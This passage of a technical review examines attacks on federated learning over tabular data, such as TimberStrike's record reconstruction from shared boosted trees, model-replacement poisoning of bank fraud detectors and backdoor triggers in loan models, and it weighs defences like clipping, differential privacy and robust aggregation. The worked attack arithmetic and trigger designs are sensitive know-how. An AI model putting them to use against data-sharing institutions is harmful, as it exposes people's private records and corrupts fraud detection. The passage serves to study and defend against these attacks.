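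Vero and colleagues left out the shrinking step, called clipping, so their defence comes with no guarantee. Clipping would matter most against a malicious server, which could choose weights that make the gradients thousands of times larger. Without clipping, noise of a fixed size would then no longer hide anything. The server could also send the same parameters repeatedly and average out the noise, so the guarantee has to cover all the rounds together.

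Clipping gradients without adding noise does little to prevent reconstruction. Clipping a whole gradient divides the weight and bias gradients by the same number, so their ratio is unchanged, and TabLeak's measure of mismatch ignores the gradient's length. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) confirmed this for a language model, with another client as the attacker. The attack recovered 100 of 128 sentences exactly with or without clipping, and none at any noise level tested. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested noise and clipping on image models, where only strong noise made the reconstructions noticeably worse.

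Noise should stop the 2026 hyperplane attack, since the attack depends on tiny differences between gradients. Diana and colleagues wrote in 2025 that noise added by each client under differential privacy was the only robust defence they knew of against their earlier method, though it makes the model somewhat worse. But the 2026 paper leaves tests of privacy defences to future work, so nobody has measured how much noise a bank would need or how much accuracy it would lose.

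The cost is a real concern, even though it was small on Adult. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, analyse it for the simple case in which the model's error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum. Near the minimum the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise stays the same size, so training never quite settles. The final error can stay above the best possible one by up to

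$$\frac{\eta \, l \, a^2 \sigma^2}{2c},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $l$ and $c$ are upper and lower limits on how sharply the bowl curves. Doubling the noise quadruples this bound. A smaller step size reduces it, but makes training slower.

Ren and Zhang instead add noise only at right angles to the true gradient, in proportion to its length. The noise therefore fades as training converges, and each step still moves as far down the true gradient as it would without noise. They report a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than existing defences on photographs and chest X-rays, but they did not test tabular data. The standard differential-privacy guarantee doesn't apply, because both the direction and the size of the noise depend on the data.

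*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) presents another defence, which changes what the clients share. Each client has a second network, a hypernetwork, that generates most of the parameters of the client's model from a private list of numbers. The client sends the server only the hypernetwork's parameters, and keeps the private list and the last part of the model. Guo and colleagues report accuracy comparable to FedAvg, but they designed the system for image models. They also argue that encryption and other cryptographic methods are too slow for large networks, but this is less of a problem for tables, where a network like TabLeak's has only about 20,000 parameters. Many organisations share decision trees instead of neural networks for tables, and *TimberStrike* (2025) demonstrates that these also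 leak records, though in a different way.

Banks that want a formal guarantee with less noise can combine secure aggregation with differential privacy. If ten banks each add enough noise to protect their own updates, the total contains ten times the variance required. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, so each bank can add a tenth of the variance, which cuts the standard deviation of the total noise to about a third. *DisAgg* describes this combination as provably preventing the reconstruction of individual data. The banks must not help the server, because if nine of them disclosed their updates and noise, only a tenth of the intended variance would protect the last one.

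## A client that reconstructs other clients' records from shared decision trees

Clients, as well as the server, can recover other clients' private records. When banks train a model together, the clients may be competitors, and each receives the shared model. With FedAvg, a client sees only an average of all the clients' updates. Banks that train decision trees together may reveal more, because some systems send each client's finished trees to all the others.

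### How boosted trees learn

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a record, such as whether income is below 30,000 dollars. The answers lead to a leaf, an endpoint that holds a number. XGBoost, a library widely used for tabular data, uses gradient boosting, which trains trees one after another so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. To make a prediction, the model adds the record's leaf values from all the trees to a starting score and converts the sum $s$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

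Let the label $y$ be 1 for a loan that the lender charged off and 0 for one that the borrower repaid. With the usual logistic loss, each record contributes two numbers to the training of the next tree:

$$g = p - y, \qquad h = p(1-p).$$

The gradient $g$ is the error of the current prediction, and the Hessian $h$ is the rate at which that error changes as the score rises. XGBoost needs only the totals of these numbers, $G$ and $H$, over groups of records. To split a group into a left and a right part, it picks the question with the largest value of

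$$\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda} + \frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda},$$

and when it stops splitting, it gives the leaf the value

$$v = -\eta \, \frac{G}{H+\lambda}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps leaf values small. All clients know both.

### Sharing trees or sharing totals

Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, has two strategies for sharing whole trees. In bagging, the server sends out the current model in every round, each client trains a new tree on its own records, and the server adds all the new trees to the model. In cyclic training, the clients take turns adding a tree. Either way, every client receives trees that other clients built from their own records. By default, XGBoost's model file also contains each leaf's Hessian total. In a third method, FedXGBllr, each client trains a complete set of trees alone in the first round. The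 server shares all the trees, and the clients then train a small neural network to weight them.

The alternative is to share totals. Each client divides every feature into ranges and adds up the gradients and Hessians of its records in each range, which gives a histogram. The server then sums the clients' histograms. In NVFlare, NVIDIA's framework, the clients receive the summed histogram and use it to find the best split. In FedTree, a research system, the server finds the split and sends it to the clients with the totals $G$ and $H$. In both systems, each client sees totals over all clients' records.

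Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, reconstructed the whole training table from some random forests, and most of it even when each tree had been trained on a random resample of the records. Their work was outside federated learning, but it bears on whether clients can safely share trees. Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE*, judged tree sharing "less likely to reveal sensitive information" because the trees become part of a final model that everyone receives anyway. That is reassuring only if the final model is safe to share, which the 2024 result gives reason to doubt.

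### Counting records in the first tree

*TimberStrike*, by Marco Di Gennaro and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, presents the first reconstruction attack on boosted trees in horizontal federated learning. The attacker is an honest-but-curious client, and the server is trustworthy. The attacker does all the analysis on its own computer, so the other clients have nothing to detect.

The attack begins with the first tree the victim trained. At that point the model gives every record the same probability, typically 0.5, so each record has a Hessian of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A leaf with a Hessian total of 12.5 therefore contains $12.5 / 0.25 = 50$ records.

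The attacker then finds the gradient total by rearranging the formula for the leaf value. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$, a leaf value of 0.111 gives

$$G = -\frac{v\,(H+\lambda)}{\eta} = -\frac{0.111 \times 13.5}{0.3} \approx -5 .$$

Each charged-off loan contributes $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ to this total and each repaid loan contributes $0.5$. A total of $-5$ means the leaf has 10 more charged-off loans than repaid ones, so 30 of its 50 loans were charged off and 20 were repaid.

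The attacker learns the ranges of some features from the questions that lead to the leaf. Suppose the leaf is for applicants with incomes below $30,000 who asked for more than $15,000. The attacker writes down 50 rows with those ranges and labels 30 of them as charged off. After doing the same for every leaf, it has a table with the right number of records and of each label, although many features are still blank.

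Under bagging, these counts are exact for every client because all clients train their first trees from the same starting score. In cyclic training, only the first client starts from that score. The others build on earlier clients' trees, so the attacker has to estimate their records' probabilities.

### Narrowing the ranges with later trees

Each later tree from the victim asks different questions, so it can narrow the ranges. The attacker has to work out which of its rows would end up in which leaf. It knows the totals $G_j$ and $H_j$ for each leaf $j$, and it can compute a gradient $g_i$ and Hessian $h_i$ for each row $i$ from the trees it has already analysed. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if row $i$ goes to leaf $j$ and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for the assignment that minimises

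$$\sum_j \left( \Big(\sum_i x_{ij}\, g_i - G_j\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_i x_{ij}\, h_i - H_j\Big)^2 \right),$$

where each row goes to exactly one leaf and only to a leaf that its known ranges allow.

In the example, the first tree raised the probability for the 50 rows from 0.5 to 0.528. Charged-off loans now have a gradient of $-0.472$, repaid loans have one of $0.528$, and both have a Hessian of $0.249$. Suppose the second tree has a leaf for incomes below 20,000 and loans above 15,000, with a Hessian total of $H = 4.24$ and a gradient total of $G = -3.03$. Only the 50 rows can reach it. Dividing $H$ by $0.249$ gives 17 records, and $G$ then implies that 12 are charge-offs and 5 are repayments. The attacker assigns incomes below 20,000 to 12 charged-off rows and 5 repaid rows, and incomes between 20,000 and 30,000 to the other 33.

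The 30 charged-off rows were identical until then, so it doesn't matter which 12 the attacker picks. After the second tree, rows in different leaves have different probabilities, which helps the attacker work out from later trees which feature values belong together.

Bagging and cyclic training make this harder. Other clients add trees to the model between the victim's trees, and the attacker has to estimate where the victim's records fall in them. Under bagging, the trees may also arrive in a different order each round. The attacker matches trees from the same client by their Hessian totals, which tend to change little between rounds. It can then tell that certain records come from the same client, but not which client.

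### Results on stroke and diabetes records

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested the attack on two public medical tables, each with a label for every patient. The stroke data has 5,110 patients, with three numerical and seven categorical features. The diabetes data has fewer than 800 patients, with eight numerical features. Three clients, one of them the attacker, held unequal shares of the data and trained 100 trees. The attacker spent at most 10 minutes on each tree, using a machine with 16 GB of memory.

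The table below gives the lowest and highest percentages of values that the attack got right across trees three to eight questions deep. The "top five" are the columns that matter most to the model's predictions.

| System | Stroke, all columns | Stroke, top five | Diabetes, all columns | Diabetes, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bagging | 76.0–82.6% | 83.8–91.1% | 56.6–64.8% | 72.3–78.0% |
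| Flower cyclic | 73.1–83.3% | 83.6–89.6% | 54.5–62.7% | 71.7–79.7% |
| FedXGBllr | 84.3–87.5% | 88.9–95.6% | 65.9–68.2% | 79.2–82.6% |
| NVFlare histograms | 82.1–86.9% | 86.6–94.1% | 64.4–67.9% | 83.0–84.5% |
| FedTree histograms | 84.9–87.6% | 92.2–94.8% | 71.7–73.4% | 86.3–88.6% |

The paper's headline range for stroke, 73.05% to 95.63%, combines the lowest result for all columns with the highest result for the top five columns. The highest result for all columns is 87.63%.

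The attack does better on important features because the trees split on them more often. The attacker can estimate a feature's importance from the trees and so judge which reconstructed values to trust. But the top five columns include the label, which is the easiest to recover because the first tree reveals how many records have each label. The label makes up a fifth of the top-five score and only a ninth or an eleventh of the score for all columns, so it probably explains some of the difference between them.

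Most of the accuracy came from the first tree. On the stroke data, the later trees added 7.2 percentage points on average. On the diabetes data they added 2.0 points, and under bagging and cyclic training they made the average result worse, because the attacker often failed to link the victim's trees correctly.

The attacker reconstructed records more accurately from the histogram systems than from bagging, but couldn't tell whose records the histogram systems had exposed. When the researchers increased the number of clients in FedTree from 3 to 30, reconstruction accuracy fell slightly between 3 and 5 clients and then stayed about the same.

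### What a guess would score

The accuracy measure is the same as TabLeak's. A reconstructed number counts as fully correct if it is within 0.319 standard deviations of the true value, and as wrong otherwise. In the diabetes data, that margin is 3.8 years for age and 2.5 points for body mass index. The paper is unclear about whether a range can count as correct. Its formula requires a single value inside the margin, but according to its text, a range that overlaps the margin also counts, which would reward vague answers.

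Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report how well guessing would score. For a feature with a bell-shaped distribution, always guessing the average would be right about 25% of the time. If we also assume that guesses at categories are right 60% of the time, guessing would score about 50% on the stroke table and 29% on the diabetes table. The real baseline is probably higher, because the measure pairs reconstructed rows with true rows to get the best overall match, which helps a guesser who varies the rows. The attacker can also base its guesses on similar records of its own.

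The diabetes results are therefore better evidence of a leak than the stroke results, even though the percentages are lower. The stroke table also contained synthetic records, which the researchers added to balance it because only 4.9% of the patients had had a stroke. If they made the two groups equal in size, nearly half of the records were synthetic, and recovering those would harm nobody.

### Why encryption against the server doesn't stop a client

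Secure aggregation hides each client's histogram from the server, but TimberStrike uses what the clients receive. In NVFlare's encrypted mode, which Xu and colleagues describe, each client bank encrypts its histogram, the server adds the encrypted histograms together, and the banks decrypt the total to build the tree. A curious bank therefore gets the same total as it would without encryption.

With only two banks, the attacking bank can also subtract its own histogram from the total to get the other bank's. NVIDIA's *NVFlare XGBoost User Guide* requires at least three clients in this mode for that reason. Two of three banks could still combine their histograms and subtract them from the total to get the third bank's.

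A client needs the tree to make predictions, so encryption can't hide the tree from it, but a system can remove the totals. Di Gennaro and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a system in which the server chooses each split and sends out only the split or the leaf value. Clients would have to trust the server with the summed histogram. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning for XGBoost* lists a similar idea, in which the server would do the calculation on encrypted data, as future work because current encryption doesn't support it well.

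NVIDIA has made a simpler change for tree sharing. Since version 2.7.2 of its framework, clients delete the Hessian totals from their trees before sending them. This should weaken the attack, but the leaf values still reveal some information. In the loan example, a precise leaf value fits 50 records with 30 charge-offs, but also 23 with 14, 77 with 46, and other larger combinations. An attacker who knows roughly how big the victim's table is could rule out many of these. The questions in the tree also remain visible.

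NVIDIA reports no test of the attack after this change. Before the change, the attack got 65.8% of values right on the diabetes data but only 8.7% on a table of 284,807 credit-card transactions. NVIDIA suggests that the attack may not pose a meaningful risk for data like the credit-card table. The result suggests that large tables are harder to reconstruct, but 8.7% is well below the score expected from guessing averages. The attack may therefore have failed for a practical reason, such as too little computing time for so many records, and an attacker with more resources might do better.

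NVIDIA also recommends raising the minimum Hessian total for a leaf. With a minimum of 100, every leaf of the first tree must contain at least 400 records, because each record adds 0.25 to the total. The attacker then learns only about large groups, but the model may miss patterns that affect fewer people.

### Adding noise to the histograms

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested one defence, differential privacy, using FedTree and the diabetes data. Each client limits the size of its records' gradients and Hessians and adds random noise to every entry in its histograms. A smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ means more noise. The second column below gives the chance that the model ranks a random patient with diabetes above a random one without it, where guessing would give 50%.

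| $\varepsilon$ per histogram (whole run) | Correct ranking | Values right, full attack | Values right, first tree only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 81.0% | 72.8% | 65.5% |
| 1 (200) | 78.1% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| 0.25 (50) | 65.0% | 61.6% | 60.0% |
| 0.125 (25) | 60.5% | 54.4% | 60.3% |

These are poor trade-offs. At the strictest setting the model was barely useful, yet an attacker who stopped after the first tree still got 60.3% of values right. The formal guarantee was also very weak, since a budget of 25 for the whole run allows one person's record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^{25}$, about 72 billion.

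Noise harms trees partly because training queries the data many times. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) explains that a tree chooses its splits level by level, so the privacy budget must be divided among the levels, and each level gets a smaller share and more noise. The small table, with fewer than 800 patients, also made the test harder. The same noise would matter less to a bank with hundreds of thousands of customers, because its totals would be much larger. FedTree's noise code was complete only for vertical federated learning, so the researchers had to extend it. The experiment is a reason to distrust the default settings, but it doesn't rule out a better design.

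Some systems don't offer this defence. In *Differential privacy applied to XGBoost*, a question on Flower's forum, gm000 reported that the program crashed when they tried to combine Flower's differential privacy with bagging. The reply explained that the feature was designed for strategies that exchange simple arrays of numbers, such as FedAvg.

### Learning about a group with a generator

An earlier, more intrusive attack by a client targeted neural networks. *Federated Learning for Tabular Data* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studied a malicious client that tries to learn the typical characteristics of a class of people, such as a competitor's customers who take out personal loans, rather than recover individual records.

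The attacker trains a generator, a second neural network that turns random numbers into synthetic records. A generator usually learns from a discriminator, a network that compares the generator's output with real examples. Because the attacker has few or no real examples of the target class, it uses a copy of the shared model as the discriminator and adjusts the generator until the shared model assigns the synthetic records to the target class.

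The attacker also poisons the training by giving some of the synthetic records a different label and adding them to its own training data. Its updates then make the shared model worse at recognising the target class. The honest clients' training corrects this, which makes the model more precise about the class and gives the generator more to learn from. The researchers recommend keeping the mislabelled records below 5% of the attacker's data, because a larger share makes it hard for the shared model to converge.

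One experiment used 5,000 bank customers and two clients. Only 1% of the attacker's customers had taken a loan, and based on them alone, borrowers' incomes appeared to range from about 50 to 150, in the dataset's units. After 1,000 rounds, the generator's records showed a range of 100 to 200, close to the true one. In another experiment, an attacker with no state employees in its data estimated that 64% of state employees had only secondary education and 34% had higher education, when the true figures were 58% and 39%. Its estimate of the sex ratio in this group was less accurate, at 0.84 men per woman when the true ratio was about 0.3. The attack works poorly for features that have little influence on the model's predictions.

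The generator's best results are partly to be expected with any useful model. If income predicts who takes out a loan, a model that predicts loans must encode that relationship, and every client agreed to share the model. The leak is therefore mostly a commercial concern, since a bank may not want rivals to learn what its borrowers earn.

The shared model's accuracy stayed above 97% during the attack, so the other clients would probably not notice it. Wu and colleagues point out that differential privacy for individual records does little to prevent this kind of attack, because the typical income of a bank's borrowers hardly depends on any one person's record.

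## A client that poisons a jointly trained fraud or intrusion detector

A client can also corrupt the shared model. Suppose ten banks train a fraud detector together, and one of them, or a criminal with access to its systems, wants the detector to overlook certain payments at the other nine. The server receives only a model update from that bank. It can't inspect the payments to see whether the bank has labelled fraudulent ones as legitimate, because the banks formed the federation to keep such records private.

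### A federation of five banks

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic picture of a jointly trained fraud detector. The team, from NVIDIA, three large banks and a security company, simulated five banks with 200,000 synthetic payments each, of which 0.5% to 0.6% were fraudulent. The average payment was about $25,000 at one bank and $1.77 million at another. The banks also had different mixes of four types of fraud, such as a large payment from an account opened hours earlier.

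The researchers measured performance by the F1-score, which is high only if the detector catches most fraud and raises few false alarms. Banks averaged 0.643 when they trained alone and 0.903 when they trained together with FedAvg, which was close to the 0.925 of a model trained on everyone's pooled records. Much of the gain came from detecting types of fraud that a bank had not seen in its own data.

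This study measured performance, and the only protection it tested was differential privacy, which lowered the F1-score from 0.920 to 0.879 at $\varepsilon = 10$ and to 0.791 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Roth and colleagues assumed that every bank was honest, and they say they did not evaluate poisoning. Their privacy method would not stop a poisoner, because each bank clips its own gradients and adds its own noise, and a dishonest bank can skip both steps.

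The result also suggests why poisoning is hard to detect. The most useful member of a federation is a bank that has seen a kind of fraud no other member has, so the other members have no records to check its contribution against.

### False records and false updates

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the records or labels and then lets training run normally. A fraudster can do this through an honest bank by getting payments mislabelled there. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the bank's training software and can send the server any model update.

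Model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the updates sent by the participants it controls, is much more powerful than data poisoning. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) compares the two on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. To make a backdoor work half the time, an attacker needed 8 participants with model poisoning and 400 with data poisoning alone. A federation of banks has far fewer members, so a single bank makes up a larger share of it than either group did of the 80,000.

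*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which make the model worse at its main task, from targeted attacks, or backdoors. Untargeted damage is fairly easy to notice in a federation because every bank receives the model and can test it on its own labelled payments, but a backdoored model would probably pass that test.

In their survey of financial systems, Zeng and colleagues describe poisoned updates that slowly push the model in the same direction over many rounds, and others that imitate the statistics of honest updates.

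### How far one bank can move the average

Take a single parameter of the fraud model. In this round, each of the nine honest banks wants to raise it by 0.02, and the attacker wants to lower it by 1. If all ten banks have the same number of records, each has a weight of 0.1, and the parameter changes by

$$9 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times (-1) = -0.082 .$$

The attacker gets less than a tenth of the change it wanted. But it knows its weight, so it can multiply its update by ten and send $-10$. The parameter then changes by $0.018 - 1 = -0.982$, almost exactly what the attacker wanted. This is called model replacement.

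The simplest defence is for the server to clip updates, shrinking any that exceed a limit. With a limit of 0.05, the honest updates pass unchanged and the attacker's shrinks to $-0.05$. The parameter then changes by $0.018 - 0.005 = 0.013$, in the same direction as the honest updates. The table shows how the result depends on the attacker's share of the records when the other nine banks hold equal shares of the rest.

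| Attacker's weight | Sends −1 | Scales up to cancel its weight | Scales up, server clips at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.010 | −0.980 | +0.019 |
| 10% | −0.082 | −0.982 | +0.013 |
| 50% | −0.490 | −0.990 | −0.015 |

A tiny bank can do as much harm as a large one unless the server clips updates. Clipping makes the harm depend on the bank's weight, but a bank with half the records can still move the parameter in the wrong direction. Each bank's weight comes from the number of records it reports, which the server can't check because it can't see the records. A federation that clips updates therefore also needs to limit weights, or a small bank could get a large bank's weight by overreporting its records.

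Real systems clip the length of the whole update rather than each parameter separately, but the effect is similar. Clipping limits the damage in each round, but the attacker can attack again in the next. In the example, the honest banks' updates also counteract the attacker's. They counteract a backdoor much less, because it affects records the banks don't have, although continued honest training tends to remove it gradually.

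### Poisoned network traffic

An intrusion detector trained on several organisations' network traffic faces the same threat. Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024) tested data poisoning on two public traffic datasets, CIC and UNSW, with about a million records each, in *Federated Learning Under Attack*. They split the training records between two clients, poisoned between 1% and 25% of one client's share, and combined the clients' neural networks with FedAvg.

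The experiments used two attacks. Label flipping marks benign traffic as malicious and vice versa. Feature poisoning leaves the labels alone and gives malicious records random values in the column that matters most to the model. The table shows the jointly trained model's accuracy for some of the shares tested.

| Share of the client's records poisoned | CIC, labels flipped | UNSW, labels flipped | CIC, feature poisoned | UNSW, feature poisoned |
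|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 80.3% | 96.8% | 80.3% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 85.5% | 96.4% | 82.0% |
| 2% | 5.4% | 9.5% | 26.9% | 85.3% |
| 3% | 96.8% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 84.3% |
| 4% | 94.9% | 80.7% | 86.1% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 18.0% | 74.3% | 46.8% |
| 25% | 92.0% | 71.0% | 96.8% | 90.2% |

Nowroozi and colleagues conclude that label flipping is easy to detect, because accuracy collapses, and that feature poisoning is hard to detect. They did not run a detector. They counted an attack as successful if accuracy and attack success rate were both at least 40%, reasoning that a server would notice a large drop in accuracy.

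These results don't support much of a conclusion, because accuracy rises and falls with no relation to the amount of poison. Flipping 1% of one client's labels changes roughly one label in 200 overall. That is unlikely to make a working detector wrong 96% of the time when flipping 25% barely affects it. More likely, the networks had hardly learned anything. A model that gives every record a 50% chance of being malicious has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and the clients' losses before any attack were 0.641 and 0.679. Small disturbances could then switch nearly all the predictions from one class to the other. The learning rate, which the researchers drew at random from a wide range, could have done this as easily as the poison.

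The attack success rates add little to the accuracy figures. For label flipping, the researchers measured accuracy against reversed labels, so the success rate is 100% minus the accuracy. For feature poisoning, the success rate is within four percentage points of the accuracy in every case they count as successful. If this rate is also a kind of accuracy, as the description suggests, a high value means the model classified the altered records correctly and the attack failed.

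### A backdoor split between three lenders

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, proposed a distributed backdoor attack in which several clients each plant a piece of the trigger. They tested it on three image datasets and a table of about 1.8 million Lending Club loans with 91 features. They divided the loans by the borrower's state among 51 clients, which act like regional lenders. The shared model sorts loans into nine statuses, such as fully paid, late or charged off.

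The trigger consisted of values in six columns, each slightly above the largest value in the data.

| Column | Trigger value |
|---|---|
| Accounts currently 120 days overdue | 10 |
| Accounts 90 or more days overdue in the past two years | 80 |
| Bankruptcies on public record | 20 |
| Derogatory public records | 100 |
| Accounts currently delinquent | 20 |
| Tax liens | 100 |

Three attackers each took two of the six trigger columns, so none of them trained on the full trigger. In every batch of 64 records, each attacker put its two trigger values into 10 records and changed their labels to the target status, an unusual status given to fully paid loans that don't meet the lender's credit policy. For comparison, a single attacker planted all six values.

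When the attackers took part in every round, the split trigger succeeded more often on the loan data than the single attacker's trigger. In a second test, each attacker sent one greatly scaled-up update and then stopped. Both backdoors worked well at first, but the single attacker's faded faster as honest training continued. A split trigger in columns that the clean model hardly used still worked 85.7% of the time after 20 more rounds, while one in important columns no longer worked at all.

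Xie and colleagues attribute the advantage to splitting the trigger, but they compared three attackers with one. Their appendix has a closer comparison, in which the single attacker attacked three times, and the split trigger still did better on the loan data. However, each of the three attackers poisoned 9 records per batch, while the single attacker poisoned 3 per batch in each attack. Both sides altered the same number of values, but the split attack used three times as many poisoned records.

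Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, separated the effect of having more attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger among them by adding a comparison in which the same number of attackers all use the full trigger. In 875 training runs on images, adding attackers raised the success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. When they tuned both versions equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In a version of the test with scaled-up updates, the success rate of one attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the rate for four attackers.

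They did not retest the loans, but the lesson probably applies there too, because an extra attacker adds weight to the average whatever the data. Their finding about when splitting helps is harder to apply to tables. Splitting worked best with the pieces in the corners of the image, and a table has no equivalent of corners because the order of its columns is arbitrary.

Lian and colleagues also found that a model trained on pieces of a trigger learns to respond to each piece. In the median case, the best single piece worked 86% as well as the full trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the full trigger. If this also holds for tables, a criminal might need to falsify only two of the six columns, and a lender that blocked one absurd value would still be exposed to the others.

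### Could a real record carry the trigger?

A human loan officer or a simple range check would reject an applicant with 20 bankruptcies and 100 tax liens. The values may also be inconsistent. If the 100 derogatory public records include bankruptcies and liens, as one would expect, there should be at least 120 of them. Applicants also don't normally supply these figures, since lenders get them from credit bureaus. Even if the trigger worked, it wouldn't get anyone a loan, because the model relies heavily on how much the borrower still owes and so predicts the status of loans already paid out. The experiment shows that a client can plant a backdoor in a model trained on tabular data, but not that anyone could profit from this one.

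In a federation, a record's feasibility matters more at prediction time than in training. The attacker runs the checks on its own training records and can turn them off. But to use the backdoor, an accomplice has to submit a record with the trigger to an honest bank, which runs its own checks, so the trigger has to look like ordinary data.

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, compared the two kinds of trigger. An out-of-bounds trigger lies beyond the column's range by a tenth of its width:

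$$\text{trigger} = \max + 0.1 \times (\max - \min).$$

If loan amounts run from 1,000 to 40,000 dollars, the out-of-bounds trigger is 43,900 dollars. The model learns it easily because no clean record has that value. An in-bounds trigger uses the most common value in each of three important columns. The researchers checked that no clean record had all three values.

They tested this on loan, forest cover, particle physics and astronomy data. With an out-of-bounds value in one column, poisoning 3% of the records was enough for a success rate near 100% in all but one case. The in-bounds trigger also came close to 100% in most cases but needed more poisoned records, up to 3%. Accuracy on clean records hardly changed. Unlike Xie and colleagues, they found no clear overall relationship in the loan data between a column's importance and how well it worked as a trigger. Less important columns did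 often work better for two of the models.

The attacker doesn't always need to falsify labels. Pleiter and colleagues also put the trigger only into records that already had the target label. On the loan data, this required twice the poisoning rate but worked about as well. It would be harder to catch in an audit, because every label is correct. (A party in vertical federated learning that has no labels must plant its backdoor in other ways.)

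### Triggers that include categories

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, designed a trigger that can use categorical as well as numerical columns. The attacker first replaces each category with a number based on how often it occurs. If $c$ is the category's count and $c_{\max}$ is the count of the most common category, the number is

$$r = \frac{c_{\max} - c}{c_{\max} - 1}.$$

With 600 employed, 300 self-employed and 100 unemployed applicants, the numbers are 0, 0.50 and 0.83. The attacker can now use gradients to find one shift $\delta$ to add to every record. It looks for a shift that minimises

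$$-\log f_t(\hat{x}) + \beta \lVert \hat{x} - m \rVert_1 + \lambda \lVert \hat{x} - m \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the shifted record, $f_t$ is the model's confidence in the target class, and $m$ contains the most common value of each column. The first term makes the trigger effective and the other two keep the record close to common values. The attacker then brings any number that has left its column's range back to the limit and rounds each category to the nearest real one.

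On Adult, the census table from the gradient inversion experiments, poisoning 2% of the records gave success rates between 93% and 99.6% across four models. The in-bounds trigger of Pleiter and colleagues succeeded only 2% to 19% of the time on the same table, which suggests that common values don't always make a good trigger. On credit-card fraud data, both methods exceeded 95%. Tajalli and colleagues report that their poisoned records also evaded popular outlier detection methods.

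These checks cover one column at a time. The method does not enforce dependencies between columns, such as the instalment formula, so a lender's checks might catch some of the shifted records. The accomplice must also be able to make the changes, and shifting income, age and occupation together is much harder than arranging an unusual loan amount.

Both studies used a single central training table that the attacker could see, whereas a client in a federation sees only its own records. If it chooses as its trigger a combination of values that never occurs at its bank, that combination may be common at another bank, whose honest records would then train the model to ignore it. But the client can poison as many of its records as it likes and scale up its update, which neither study allowed.

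Some defences don't transfer either. Spectral Signatures, the most effective one that Pleiter and colleagues tested, looks for training records that produce unusual activity inside the model, but a federated server has no training records to examine. Fine-pruning needs only the model and some clean data, so an honest bank could use it. It removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean records, then briefly retrains the model. In a test on forest data, it cut a backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2% and lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 92.1%. But CatBack survived fine-pruning in more than three quarters of its tests.

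### Replacing the average

The server can also combine the updates in a way that gives extreme ones less influence. Suppose ten equally weighted banks send these changes for one parameter:

$$-10,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.02,\ 0.02,\ 0.02,\ 0.02,\ 0.03,\ 0.03,\ 0.30 .$$

The first update comes from the attacker, and the last from an honest bank that mostly serves large companies and sees different kinds of fraud. The plain average is $-0.954$. The median (the middle of the sorted list) and a trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest) are both 0.02. Both rules block the attack, but they also remove the influence of the honest corporate bank. The nine honest updates alone average 0.051.

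Distance-based rules compare whole updates instead of single parameters. Krum assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. It gives each update $\Delta_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to it. A low score means that the update has plenty of similar neighbours. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score, and Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest.

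Xie and colleagues tested several such rules on the loan data. Multi-Krum, with ten clients and $f = 3$, largely stopped both the split and the single-attacker backdoors. So did Bulyan, a stricter rule based on Krum. Two gentler rules failed. Replacing the average with an approximate geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, only slowed the single attacker. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, could not distinguish the attackers from honest lenders.

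Multi-Krum's success is encouraging, but the test was easy. All 51 clients were slices of one company's loan book, with the same lending policy and column definitions. Xie and colleagues suggest that the honest clients' updates quickly settled on a shared direction, which made the attackers stand out. They also did not design the attack to evade Multi-Krum. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) evaluates another defence on Lending Club loans, also divided by state, so its clients are similarly alike.

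Real banks differ more, and this helps the attacker. In the image experiments of Xie and colleagues, backdoors got past the two gentler rules more easily when the honest clients' data varied more. With ten clients and $f = 3$, Multi-Krum discards three updates in every round, however many attackers there are. If only one bank is malicious, at least two of the discarded updates come from honest banks, and these will often be the same two banks.

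In Roth and colleagues' simulation of five banks, each bank rescaled its own payment amounts, which would have removed some of the differences between them, but each still saw its own mix of fraud. If only one bank regularly saw fraud through dormant accounts, combining the banks' updates by median could discard what that bank had learned, and the others would lose the protection they joined the federation to get. The study used plain averaging and two variants of it, so it doesn't show how large that loss would be.

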